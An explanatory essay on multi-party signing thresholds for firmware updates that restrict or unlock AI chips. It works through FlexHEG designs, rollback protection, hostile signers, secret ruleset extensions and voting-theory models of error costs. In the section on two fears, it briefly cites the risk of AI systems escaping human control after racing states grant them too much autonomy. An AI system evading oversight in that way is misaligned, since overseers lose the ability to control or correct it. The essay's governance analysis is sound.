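# Asymmetric signing thresholds for tightening and loosening restrictions on AI chips

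## What a signed chip update is and what a signing threshold controls

An asymmetric signing threshold is a rule under which a device needs more approvals to accept one kind of software update than another. For AI chips, several states or institutions would each hold a cryptographic key, and the rules about what the chips may compute would change only when enough key holders signed an update. Tightening the rules might take a few signatures and loosening them many, or the reverse.

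No multilateral regime of this kind exists as of December 2026. The closest thing to law is a national bill, the US Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling to China and would require some means of tracking where advanced AI chips are. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might add to its annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would let periodic on-site audits count as the required security mechanism, without any change to the chip. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also treats remote location checks as a proposal. Shared control over a chip's rules is further off. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms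 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) surveyed the tools that a treaty on AI would need and found that most of them required years of research first.

### How a chip decides which update to accept

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most of the proposals are aimed at NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU depends on firmware, which the US standards agency NIST describes as software that controls a device's hardware at a low level and stays in memory when the power is off. Firmware runs underneath anything the customer installs, so a rule there is harder to evade than a rule in ordinary software.

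A chip checks an update's digital signature to determine whether the update is genuine. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign an update, the signer's computer reduces the file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed.

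The chip also needs a record of which public keys to trust, stored where the owner cannot change it. Caliptra, an open design for the security core of data-centre chips, keeps a hash of the manufacturer's public keys in fuses on the chip, according to its publisher, CHIPS Alliance. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contribute to the design. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, a small security processor starts from code in permanent memory and authenticates the next piece of firmware, which then verifies and loads the one after it (Linux kernel documentation, *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*). This process, called Secure Boot, admits only firmware that NVIDIA has signed (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025), so the manufacturer is currently the only signer.

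A signature remains valid even after attackers learn to exploit a flaw in the firmware it covers, so a flawed version signed three years ago still passes the check. Rollback protection makes the chip refuse old versions even when their signatures are valid. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, each firmware release carries a security number, and the chip stores the lowest number it will accept in fuses that cannot be reset once burned. A release numbered 10 can set the minimum at 7, which leaves versions 7 to 9 available if something goes wrong. A similar restriction already applies to some NVIDIA machines. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, the company does not support a return to Hopper server firmware 1.7.1 or earlier for users who run its confidential-computing features on version 1.8.0 or later.

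Rollback protection matters more under shared rules, because without it an owner who disliked a new restriction could reinstall last year's permissive firmware. But it also prevents anyone from undoing a mistake by returning to an older version. The Caliptra specification states that if a release raises the minimum version in the chip's fuses by mistake, the only remedy is a new release numbered at or above that minimum. Where several signers control the rules, the new release needs their signatures too, so the threshold for loosening restrictions is also the threshold for repairing a mistaken one.

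### Counting signatures

In a k-of-n scheme, n parties hold keys and an update needs valid signatures from any k of them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the procedure for FlexHEG, a proposed design in which a tamper-resistant second processor enforces rules on an AI chip. The processor hashes the new firmware and goes through the attached signatures one at a time. It skips any signer not on its authorised list and any it has already counted, and checks the remaining signatures against the stored public keys. It accepts the update once it has k valid signatures and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

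Small signing thresholds are already in use. NVIDIA and the equipment maker both sign some firmware on NVIDIA's DRIVE platform for vehicles, and the device validates it twice, according to NVIDIA's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries*. CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes a similar arrangement for Caliptra, in which the manufacturer vouches for the firmware and the owner authorises its installation. Both are two-of-two schemes between commercial partners, so either partner can stop an update.

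If changing the rules requires signatures from five of seven signers, any three can block a change by refusing, because only four remain. In general, with n signers and a threshold of k, an update fails if b signers refuse and the remaining n − b are fewer than k. The smallest b for which this happens is n − k + 1, and a group of that size is called a blocking minority. (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the FlexHEG report on treaties, gives n − k, which is one too few, because when two of seven refuse, the other five can still sign.) The threshold and the blocking minority always add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold from five to six lowers the blocking minority from three to two, and requiring all seven signatures gives every signer a veto.

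The chip counts only the signatures it receives, so it cannot distinguish a deliberate refusal from a lost key or a ministry that has not yet answered. Outsiders may not be able to tell them apart either. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature proves someone approved an update, but proving that a signer did not approve one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key.

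*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, concludes that whoever holds the key for signing a chip's licences is the governing authority, whether that is a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives, a set number of whom must sign. In the FlexHEG design, an update can also change who may sign later updates and how many signatures those updates need. Under a five-of-seven rule, five signers could therefore use one update to remove the other two, unless the chip's permanent code forbids it.

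### Restricting, unlocking and patching

If the threshold depends on what an update does, the signers need a way to classify updates. The cleanest way is to compare the set of everything the chip will run before and after the update, including the conditions on size, place and purpose. A restricting update only removes things from this set, and an unlocking update only adds them. A mixed update removes some things and adds others. A security patch should leave the set unchanged.

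A location rule is a simple example of restriction. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips might refuse to operate unless they can verify that they are near a trusted landmark. Installing that rule on a chip that previously worked anywhere would limit where it works without allowing it to do anything new. For unlocking, the treaty report sketches a regime that begins by banning all workloads above some moderate amount of computation and then adds exceptions for particular types. Each exception permits more workloads without banning any others.

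NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists an ordinary patch that fixes a minor memory leak in the management controller, the small computer that supervises a server full of GPUs. The patch doesn't change what anyone is permitted to do. An earlier release for the same controller, 23.09.20, was mixed. It enabled remote clearing of stored settings, disabled an old login method after a factory reset, and included security fixes, so an owner who wanted the security fixes also got the other two changes.

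The patch class is the least stable of these, because "what a chip permits" can mean what its rules allow or what the chip will actually do. Suppose the rules cap the size of a training run and a bug lets some runs exceed the cap. Fixing the bug doesn't change the rules, but it stops runs that owners could do before, so an owner who relied on the bug will call the update a restriction. Protections can also remove legitimate functions. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode disables the performance counters that programmers use to tune their code, because an attacker could use them to infer a workload's behaviour. NVIDIA had to provide a separate developer mode to restore them.

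The release that fixed the memory leak also added a Microsoft key to the keys used by the server's Secure Boot. This is routine on a commercial server, but on a jointly governed chip, a new trusted key could mean a new signer, and a test that checks only the current permitted set would still pass the update as a patch.

It is easy to tell a tightening update from a loosening one when the update changes a single number, such as a cap. Petrie and Aarne propose something similar, with a smaller majority for changes to a parameter file within a set range and a supermajority for updates to the whole system. Updates to arbitrary firmware can't be classified this easily. Petrie and Aarne cite Rice's theorem, which limits what an automatic procedure can decide about the behaviour of programs in general, as a possible limit on checking AI workloads. The same limit applies to comparing two versions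 of a chip's rules. Either a person has to judge whether an update tightens or loosens the rules, or the design has to keep the rules simple enough that no judgment is needed.

### When nobody signs

What a threshold protects depends on the chip's default state, meaning what the chip does if the signers approve nothing. Petrie and Aarne describe two designs. In the first, the signers publish approved updates and owners install them when they like. If an update needs five of seven signatures, three signers who refuse to sign can only keep the existing rules in place. In the second, the chip needs a new licence at intervals and stops when the last one runs out. If a renewal also needs five signatures, three signers can halt every chip by refusing to sign.

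A formal threshold for restrictive updates may not determine how many signers it takes to restrict chips. A treaty might require six signatures to tighten the rules, but if chips stop by default and renewal takes five signatures, three signers can impose the tightest possible restriction by withholding theirs.

The voluntary design has the opposite problem. Owners will install updates that give them more freedom and ignore those that give them less, so the rules in force can only loosen over time, as the treaty report points out. Security flaws go unpatched for the same reason. Rollback protection doesn't help, because it only stops owners from returning to older versions. The report also considers a compromise in which a chip whose rules have expired falls back to a baseline ruleset, a fixed minimum of permitted computing, but judges this very hard to build in early versions.

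### Two fears

People who worry about dangerous uses of AI fear that unlocking will be too easy. Petrie and colleagues have in mind terrorists who use AI to develop biological or cyber weapons, and systems that escape human control because states in a race gave them too much autonomy. Those same states would probably hold signing keys, and a state that thinks it is losing the race has a strong reason to vote for looser limits. This fear is hard to answer because the effects of unlocking may be irreversible. Suppose five signers lift a limit on training, a laboratory trains a dangerous model within weeks, and the signers change their minds. They can restrict the chips again but cannot recall the model, which by then may be running on older hardware that the rules never covered. On this view, unlocking should need something near consensus, because a mistaken approval may do permanent harm,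 while a mistaken refusal causes delay.

The opposite fear is that a few signers will stop everyone's chips. Those chips also do a great deal of harmless work, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) rejects the full-chip kill switch as too drastic partly because it disrupts other workloads on the same system. A jointly governed regime could disrupt computing across whole countries at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes authorities withholding the licence signal from smuggled chips. A coalition able to do that might also withhold it from lawful chips and demand concessions for turning them back on. In the worst case, described in the treaty report, a signer secretly finds a way to bypass the mechanism on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for anyone else's. Its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept running. Signers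 with a controlling share of the votes could also pass a rule that throttles only the type of chip one rival depends on.

Requiring more signatures to unlock chips guards against unlocking them too easily, but it also lets a smaller group keep them locked. Each signature added to the threshold reduces by one the number of signers needed to block an unlock, and those signers can still block it after the reason for locking the chips has gone.

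## Unequal thresholds worked through for nine signers

Suppose nine signers govern a set of chips. An update that tightens restrictions needs kT signatures, and one that loosens them needs kL. If the signers approve no update, the chips keep their current rules. Assume for now that each signer has a fixed view on one proposed restriction and signs only updates that match that view.

### Imposing a restriction and keeping it

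A group can impose the restriction on its own if it has at least kT members. To keep it in force, the group must also be able to stop everyone else from unlocking the chips, so it must be a blocking minority for unlocking updates, which takes n − kL + 1 members. The smallest group that can do both therefore has

max(kT, n − kL + 1)

members. Under a rule of 3 to restrict and 7 to unlock, both terms equal three. Three signers can lock the chips, and the other six, one signature short, cannot undo it.

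The formula takes the larger of two numbers, the signers needed to impose a restriction and the signers needed to keep it, so raising either to five protects the majority. With thresholds of 5 to restrict and 7 to unlock, it takes five signers to impose a restriction, though three can keep an existing one in place. With 3 to restrict and 5 to unlock, three signers can impose a restriction, but it takes five to keep it. A minority of four or fewer can both impose and keep a restriction only when the threshold to restrict (kT) is 4 or less and the threshold to unlock (kL) is 6 or more.

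### What the two thresholds add up to

Let r be the number of signers who favour the restriction. They can pass it if r is at least kT, the tightening threshold, and the others can remove it if 9 − r is at least kL, the loosening threshold. When kT + kL = 10, which is n + 1, exactly one of these conditions holds for every value of r. The number of supporters then determines whether the restriction applies, and the rule already in force has no advantage. This is true even when kT = 3 and kL = 7, although loosening then requires seven of the nine signers. Those thresholds favour restriction, because three supporters are enough to impose it if the chips start out open or keep it if they start out locked.

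| To restrict | To unlock | Sum | Where the votes alone don't settle the rules | Smallest group that can impose and keep a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | nowhere | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | nowhere | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | nowhere | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | nowhere | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | 3 or 4 supporters: neither change passes | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 4 or 5 supporters: neither change passes | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 or 4 supporters: both changes pass | 5 |

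If the two thresholds add up to more than ten, there is a status-quo zone, in which neither side has enough signers to change the current rule. For example, if tightening takes five signatures and loosening takes seven, three or four supporters of a restriction are too few to impose it but enough to prevent its removal. Two groups of signers with identical views could then have different rules, only because one group's chips started out locked.

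*Special majorities rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2006) argues that supermajority rules arbitrarily favour the status quo only when they require more votes for one option than for the other. Requiring the same supermajority for both options removes that bias but often produces no decision. Goodin and List prove that a voting rule can have any two of three properties, but not all three: a veto for minorities, equal treatment of the options, and a result whenever one side has more votes. For nine signers, thresholds of 5 and 5 give up the veto, 4 and 6 give up equal treatment, and 6 and 6 leave some votes undecided, in which case the chip keeps its old rules.

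If the two thresholds sum to less than ten, opposing sides can keep reversing each other. If restricting takes 3 signatures, unlocking takes 5, and three signers favor restriction, those three can restrict the chips on Monday, the other six can unlock them on Tuesday, and the three can restrict them again on Wednesday. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) study which voting rules a society would keep if it could vote to change them. They warn of this kind of cycling under rules that need less than a majority, and add that it can't happen where a decision is irreversible, such as a declaration of war. Unlocking is partly irreversible because a model trained on Tuesday still exists after Wednesday's restriction, so a side that wants to train something dangerous needs to unlock the chips only once.

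### Deriving the threshold from the cost of mistakes

Goodin and List say that anyone who favours one option must justify both the bias and its strength. For chips, an obvious reason is that one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other. To see how large a bias this justifies, suppose the signers all want the same outcome and disagree only about whether some use of the chips is dangerous.

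Let q be the probability, before anyone votes, that the danger is real. Each signer judges independently and is right with probability p, which is above one half. Cmiss is the cost of leaving a real danger unrestricted, and Cfalse is the cost of restricting a harmless use. Every vote for restriction multiplies the odds of danger by p/(1−p), and every vote against divides them by the same amount. After r votes for and n − r against, the odds of danger are

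q/(1−q) × (p/(1−p))^(2r − n).

Restricting is the better choice when these odds multiplied by Cmiss are at least Cfalse. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the threshold:

r ≥ n/2 + ln[(1−q)·Cfalse / (q·Cmiss)] / (2·ln(p/(1−p))).

The first term is half the number of signers. The second lowers the threshold when a missed danger is likely or would do serious harm, and raises it when false alarms are the greater worry. The formula is the equal-skill case of a theorem that Nitzan and Paroush proved in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (1984) for a decision-maker who consults a panel of experts.

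This example assumes that each signer is right 70% of the time and that the danger is as likely to be real as not. If missing a real danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives 3.14, so restriction should need four of the nine votes. If it is a hundred times as bad, the formula gives 1.78, so two votes are enough. When the other seven signers see no danger in the evidence, there is still about a 1.4% chance that the danger is real, which is above the 1% risk that justifies restriction at that ratio.

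The table shows how often nine such signers make each mistake. The average cost per decision is in units of one needless restriction.

| Signatures to restrict | Real danger missed | Harmless use restricted | Average cost at 10 to 1 | Average cost at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 54% | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 27% | 0.26 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.54 | 4.99 |

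The two-vote rule almost never misses a danger, but it restricts four harmless uses out of five.

The same calculation fixes the unlocking threshold. If four votes justify a restriction, the chips should be open whenever fewer than four signers see a danger, that is, when at least six do not. The thresholds are therefore 4 to restrict and 6 to unlock, or 2 and 8 at the higher cost ratio. They always add up to ten because the model counts only the cost of having the wrong rules. A status-quo zone makes sense only if switching itself has a high cost, for instance by ruining training runs already under way when a restriction comes suddenly.

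These thresholds depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured for a chip regime. If the prior probability of danger is 10% instead of 50%, the threshold is five votes, a simple majority, at a ratio of 10 to 1, and four votes at 100 to 1. At a 50% prior, signers who are right 90% of the time should need four votes at either ratio, because each vote is stronger evidence and the ratio matters less. If they are right only 60% of the time, the threshold at 100 to 1 falls below zero. Under a corollary by Nitzan and Paroush, the decision-maker should then act without consulting the experts, which for chips would mean restricting by default, with no vote.

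Nitzan and Paroush also let the experts differ in skill, and show that the best rule weights each vote by ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A signer who is right 90% of the time should then count about 2.6 times as much as one who is right 70% of the time. A chip could apply such weights by giving some signers extra keys, though rival governments seem unlikely to agree on whose judgment is worth more.

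The formula assumes that signers recognise danger and safety equally well. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule in a more general framework, and dropping this assumption changes the result a great deal. Suppose each signer spots 60% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in only 10% of harmless cases. At 10 to 1, two votes should then be enough to restrict, because each vote for restriction is strong evidence. If signers instead spot 90% of dangers but raise false alarms in 40% of harmless cases, the threshold should be six. So when signers raise the alarm easily, the best rule may require more than a bare majority to restrict, even if missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

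### Adding three hostile signers

All of this assumes that the signers are honest. Cryptographers instead assume that some key holders work for an adversary. Shoup (2000), in *Practical Threshold Signatures*, uses separate numbers for the players an adversary controls, t, and the signatures needed, k. He requires k to be at least t + 1, so that the corrupt players can't sign anything alone, and at most n − t, so that the honest players can sign without them. The two numbers remain separate in current work such as *LaTSEC* (2026), a signature scheme that can also identify participants who sabotage a signing session, although it can't supply their missing signatures.

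With three hostile signers out of nine, every threshold should lie between four and six. Restricting must need at least four signatures, or the three could lock everyone's chips. Unlocking must also need at least four, or the three could unlock chips on their own, and at most six, or they could keep chips locked forever. The limit of six applies to restricting too if the hostile signers might want to protect a dangerous use of their own. Requiring four signatures to restrict and six to unlock passes this test and also satisfies the ten-to-one cost calculation. The hundred-to-one answer, two to restrict and eight to unlock, fails because two hostile signers could impose a restriction and then block its removal.

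How far apart the two thresholds can be depends on how many hostile signers the design has to withstand. With one hostile signer, thresholds can range from 2 to 8, so the widest safe pair is 2 and 8. With two, the widest safe pair is 3 and 7. With four, both thresholds must be 5, so restricting and unlocking each need a simple majority. Five hostile signers defeat every design, since they can always refuse to sign. Gennaro's slides *Threshold Signature Schemes* state that, for this reason, n must be greater than 2t, where n is the total number of signers and t is the number of hostile ones.

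The test rules out only what hostile signers can do by themselves. Shoup notes that a valid signature proves the approval of at least k − t honest players, which is just one for a restriction under 4 and 6. Suppose the three hostile signers vote for every restriction, while each of the six honest ones is right 70% of the time. A harmless use is then restricted if even one honest signer makes a mistake, which happens in 88% of cases, compared with 27% when all nine are honest. Raising the restricting threshold to six lowers the 88% to 26%. But if the hostile signers oppose every restriction instead, a threshold of six requires all six honest signers to recognise a real danger, which happens only 12% of the time. A threshold of four requires only four of them to recognise it, which happens 74% of the time.

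Hostile signers can also sign both ways. With thresholds of 4 and 6, they could join one honest signer to approve a restriction and three others to remove it, so a sum of ten no longer prevents cycling. To prevent this, any restricting group and any unlocking group must share at least one honest signer, which means the two thresholds must add up to at least n + t + 1. Here that is 13, but two thresholds of at most six add up to no more than 12. Ten signers could meet the condition, with seven signatures required for either change. In general, this protection requires n to be greater than 3t, the same condition Shoup gives when he applies his scheme to computers that must agree on a decision even though some of them are faulty.

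Even if everyone is honest, thresholds of four signatures to tighten and six to loosen let four signers impose a restriction on the other five and keep it in place. Raising the tightening threshold to five would prevent this but increase the share of real dangers missed from 2.5% to 9.9%, at the accuracy assumed here.

### Blocs and strategic votes

Allies share intelligence, and smaller states often follow a larger partner, so the signers' judgments aren't independent. Suppose the nine signers form three blocs of three, and each bloc acts on a single judgment that is right 70% of the time. Reaching four signatures then takes two blocs, so the threshold is six in practice. The chance of missing a real danger rises from 2.5% with independent signers to 22%.

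With three effective voters instead of nine, the cost formula at 10 to 1 gives a threshold of one bloc, or three signatures. But the design must also prevent three hostile signers from acting alone, so no threshold satisfies both tests. If all nine signers follow one opinion, the group is wrong 30% of the time at any threshold. Nitzan and Paroush's *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* examines how far such results depend on independence and identifies the best rule for voters whose decisions are totally interdependent. For a chip regime, the choice of signers may matter more than the number of signatures, because three states that rely on one intelligence service add little more information than one of them would.

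Voters may also act on what they think the others know. In the best-known result, from research on juries, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) shows in a model that requiring a unanimous verdict can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that larger juries may convict more innocent people. A juror's vote under unanimity changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that if the other eleven are all convinced, the doubts are probably mistaken, and vote to convict as well. When several jurors reason this way, their votes no longer reflect their own views of the evidence.

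The result applies to the basic configuration in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which would have all approvers sign every rule change. Suppose unlocking needs nine of nine signatures, each signer is right 70% of the time, and one sees signs of danger. Its refusal changes the outcome only if the other eight have signed. If those eight signed on their honest judgment, the odds that unlocking is safe are about 377 to 1, even after counting the doubter's own evidence. The doubter should therefore sign if wrongly unlocking is 10 or even 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing to unlock.

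If everyone expects this, the eight signatures mean less, and the doubters settle on signing only some of the time, about 35% in the model at 10 to 1. The signers then unlock a real danger about 1 time in 250, compared with 1 in 50,000 if everyone voted honestly, and they still refuse 86% of harmless requests. If the two errors are equally bad, unanimity does worse than a simple majority on both. It unlocks 20% of real dangers and refuses 48% of harmless requests, while a majority makes each error 9.9% of the time.

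At the cost-based threshold of six, honest voting is also the best strategy. A doubter's vote matters only when five others have signed and three have refused. Those votes and the doubter's own evidence put the odds of safety at 7 to 3, below the 10 to 1 needed to justify signing, so the doubter refuses. With a threshold of seven, the doubter's vote matters only when six others have signed, which raises the odds to 12.7 to 1 and gives the doubter a reason to sign. An unlocking threshold higher than the error costs justify may therefore provide less caution than it seems to.

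A later paper, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, extended these models to include communication and mistrials. Both have counterparts in diplomacy, since governments would talk before signing and could propose a failed update again. But talking helps most when participants want the same thing, and a government that expects to gain from a rival's locked chips has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

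### Patches and changes to the thresholds

Carefully chosen thresholds fail if there is an easier way to make the same change. Suppose security patches need only two signatures so that repairs can go out quickly, and the chip accepts anything labelled as a patch. Two signers can then restrict or unlock the chips by putting the change in a patch. If a patch needs kP signatures and can carry any change, the real thresholds are the smaller of kT and kP for restricting and the smaller of kL and kP for unlocking. With kP = 2, thresholds of 4 for restricting and 6 for unlocking both fall to 2, so any three hostile signers can restrict or unlock the chips. With kP = 5, the unlocking threshold still falls from 6 to 5. If four signers favour a restriction and five oppose it, each side can again undo the other's work.

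Requiring six signatures for a patch preserves the thresholds of four for tightening and six for loosening. Three hostile signers couldn't block a repair on their own, but they could if one honest signer was slow to answer or had lost its key, and attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime. The alternative is to make sure that a patch can't change what the chips permit, which depends on how the chip or its signers classify updates. A mixed update should need the higher threshold of six, because otherwise anyone with four signatures could pass a large unlock by attaching a small restriction to it.

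The most powerful kind of update changes the thresholds. If such an update counts as restricting, four signers can raise the unlocking threshold from six to nine. Any one signer can then keep the chips locked, even if the other eight want to unlock them. If changing the thresholds takes only five signatures, five signers can lower the unlocking threshold to five and unlock the chips. Changing the thresholds must therefore require at least as many signatures as the highest threshold that can be changed.

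In California, school bond and tax measures needed two-thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. Barberà and Jackson recount that Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% in 2000 after passing with 53.4% of the vote, which was below both the old threshold and the new one.

Barberà and Jackson describe a constitution as two numbers, the votes needed for ordinary changes (s) and the votes needed to change s (S). They call it self-stable if no alternative to s has the support of S or more voters. When the same number is used for both, there may be no stable choice. In one of their examples, five voters differ in how likely they are to want change in future. Three of them would lower a threshold of three to two, but the other two would then have enough votes to raise it back to three. Setting S separately solves the problem. Majority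 rule for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity, but a two-thirds requirement is not always enough. In another example, 11 of 16 voters, just over two-thirds, want to lower the threshold below a majority.

Their model has a single threshold for moving away from the status quo, so its theorems don't carry over directly to a chip with separate thresholds for restricting and unlocking, but the chip still needs a separate rule for changing those thresholds. If restricting takes four signatures and unlocking takes six, changing the thresholds should take at least six, or it becomes an easier route to unlocking. It can't take more than six if three signers are hostile, because only six others are left to sign. Requiring all nine signatures would make the thresholds more stable, but if the same rule governed the list of signers, a lost key could never be replaced,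 because replacing it would require a signature from that key.

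## The FlexHEG proposal for rules on AI chips

FlexHEG, the most detailed published design for jointly signed chip rules, uses the same threshold for tightening and loosening the rules but a different one for renewing them. In the basic configuration in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, every signer must approve a new ruleset, but a majority can renew the current one. With nine signers, it would take nine signatures to tighten or loosen the rules and five to renew them.

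The idea came from David Dalrymple (better known as davidad), a researcher in AI safety and computer science. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same quorum for every firmware update and left open what should happen after a faulty update or the theft of a signing key. The three reports of April 2025, commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, cover in more detail who should sign what.

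### The processor and its enclosure

FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The processor sits between the chip and everything outside it, where it can inspect the data and instructions going in and out and block those that break the rules. The enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor. If its sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

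The guarantee processor holds the signers' public keys, loaded at assembly, and a clock it uses to check whether a ruleset has expired. Petrie and Aarne consider replacing the clock with a counter of processor cycles, but an owner could then leave chips idle to save up running time under the old rules.

The hardware can have its own threshold. If two rival blocs don't trust each other's processors, each could supply one, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed. A backdoor in one bloc's processor then couldn't loosen the rules, but it could lock the device by making the outputs differ, however many signatures a restriction officially needs. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a single compromised processor might sabotage a chip this way. They also suggest using three processors and following any two that agree, which would remove the problem as long as only one is compromised.

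### Smaller majorities for smaller changes

Petrie and Aarne suggest letting a smaller majority change parameters within a set range. Suppose updating the whole system takes seven of nine signers, and changing a parameter takes five. If the rules cap training runs at 10^26 operations and let the cap range from 10^25 to 10^27, five signers can move the cap anywhere in that range, but moving it outside the range takes at least seven.

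This scheme sorts updates by the size of the change, regardless of direction. Direction would be easy to add for a single number. Lowering the cap might take four signatures and raising it six, with seven still needed to go beyond the range. The range would limit the damage a hasty or self-interested group could do in either direction. A series of small steps couldn't get around it, because its ends stay fixed.

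The protection this gives depends on where the range begins and ends. If the bottom is too low for any useful training run, five signers can stop training without changing the firmware. Lowering the top would take seven signatures, even though it can become too high over time as better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computation.

A parameter file also makes it simpler to choose the threshold. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for checking signatures takes the required number of signatures, k, as an input and doesn't examine what the update does, so something else has to supply k. If a file contains only numbers, the chip can choose k itself by applying the lower threshold when every number is in range, but someone still has to classify new firmware.

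### Why extensions need fewer signatures

In the treaty report's basic configuration, the signers would probably be a few major states or groups of states. Each ruleset they approve has an expiry date, three months away in the report's example, and a chip locks down when its ruleset expires. A ruleset's lifetime might start at one month while bugs are common, grow as the firmware matures, and shrink again if AI begins to develop faster than the signers can update the rules.

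Unanimity is meant to ensure that new rules reflect real agreement about a danger rather than one group's politics. But it also lets the signer most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Adding signers makes unanimity harder to reach. If each signer independently has a 90% chance of approving a justified restriction, three signers will all approve it 73% of the time, but nine will only 39% of the time. The treaty report therefore proposes a small group and suggests that smaller states could share one signature as a bloc.

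Without a separate rule for extensions, the signers would have to agree unanimously before every expiry date. If one signer held out, all the chips would lock, so a state that depended less on AI than the others could demand concessions every three months. Letting a majority extend the current rules removes this threat, because those rules stay in place when negotiations fail. It is also easier to justify than letting a majority write new rules, because every signer has already accepted the current ones.

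The extension protects the other signers from a shutdown but leaves them bound by the existing rules. If eight signers want to lift a restriction and one refuses, the eight can only extend the restriction or let their chips stop. Likewise, one signer that profits from loose rules can block any tightening as long as a majority prefers those rules to a shutdown. In the nine-signer table, the two thresholds add up to 18, so the existing rule survives with anywhere from one to eight supporters.

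Under unanimity, nobody can replace a lost key, so losing one would have the same effect as a permanent refusal. The remaining signers could only extend the last ruleset. Security patches are no easier to approve, since every firmware update needs all the signatures.

### Hostages and secret extensions

Extensions would be safest against hostage-taking if they needed only one signature, an option the treaty report considers. But a signer could then undercut a restriction it had just agreed to. For example, all nine signers might approve a ruleset that bans a training method after new evidence shows it to be dangerous. One of them could also privately sign an extension of the old ruleset and load it onto chips in some of its data centres. Those chips would hold a valid, unexpired ruleset and couldn't detect that a newer one exists. Rollback protection wouldn't help, because they never installed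 the new version. The state could keep using the dangerous method while its rivals obeyed the ban.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder to extend the old rules secretly, but it brings back the hostage problem. If an extension needs e of the nine signatures, any e signers can secretly extend the old rules, and any 10 − e signers can stop every chip by refusing to sign either an extension or a new ruleset.

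| Signatures needed to extend | Signers who could extend in secret | Refusals that stop every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to ten, so more protection against one abuse means less against the other. A majority of five protects equally against both. Majority rule works less well in a small group. If there are three signers, any two can threaten the third with a shutdown, though they would lose their own chips as well. The treaty report adds that some people might welcome such leverage, because a group could use it to make the others share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

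Two technical measures might make secret extensions harder. Chips could report which firmware version they are running, with rollback protection to stop them from returning to an earlier version afterwards. But a state could still move some chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit. Alternatively, each signer's private key could sit inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting rulesets or extensions. How to build this remains a research question.

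A state can also gain time without any secret signature by waiting to install the new ruleset until its rivals have installed theirs, as long as its old ruleset has not expired. If rulesets last three months, the delay could last up to three months, so a ruleset's lifetime determines how quickly a new restriction takes full effect.

### When one signer has broken the lock

Majority extensions help less if a signer has found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. The other signers can keep their chips running, but only under the existing rules and with the flaw still in the firmware. Fixing the flaw requires the cheater's signature, as does lifting the restrictions that now apply only to its rivals. The treaty report warns that the mere possibility of this could make a binding ruleset unacceptable to many important states.

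Its appendix offers a simple model of when cheating pays. Two sides each value the agreement at 1, winning an uncontrolled AI race at W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If a race would end in catastrophe with probability c, and otherwise the first side to cheat would win with probability w, neither side gains by cheating as long as

W × (1 − c) × w < 1.

With W at 1.5 and c, the risk of catastrophe, at 10%, the agreement is stable if the cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. A unanimity rule for unlocking raises that chance, because the victims can't legally release their own chips in response. If the cheater's chance reached 90%, the agreement would hold only if both sides put the risk of catastrophe above 26%.

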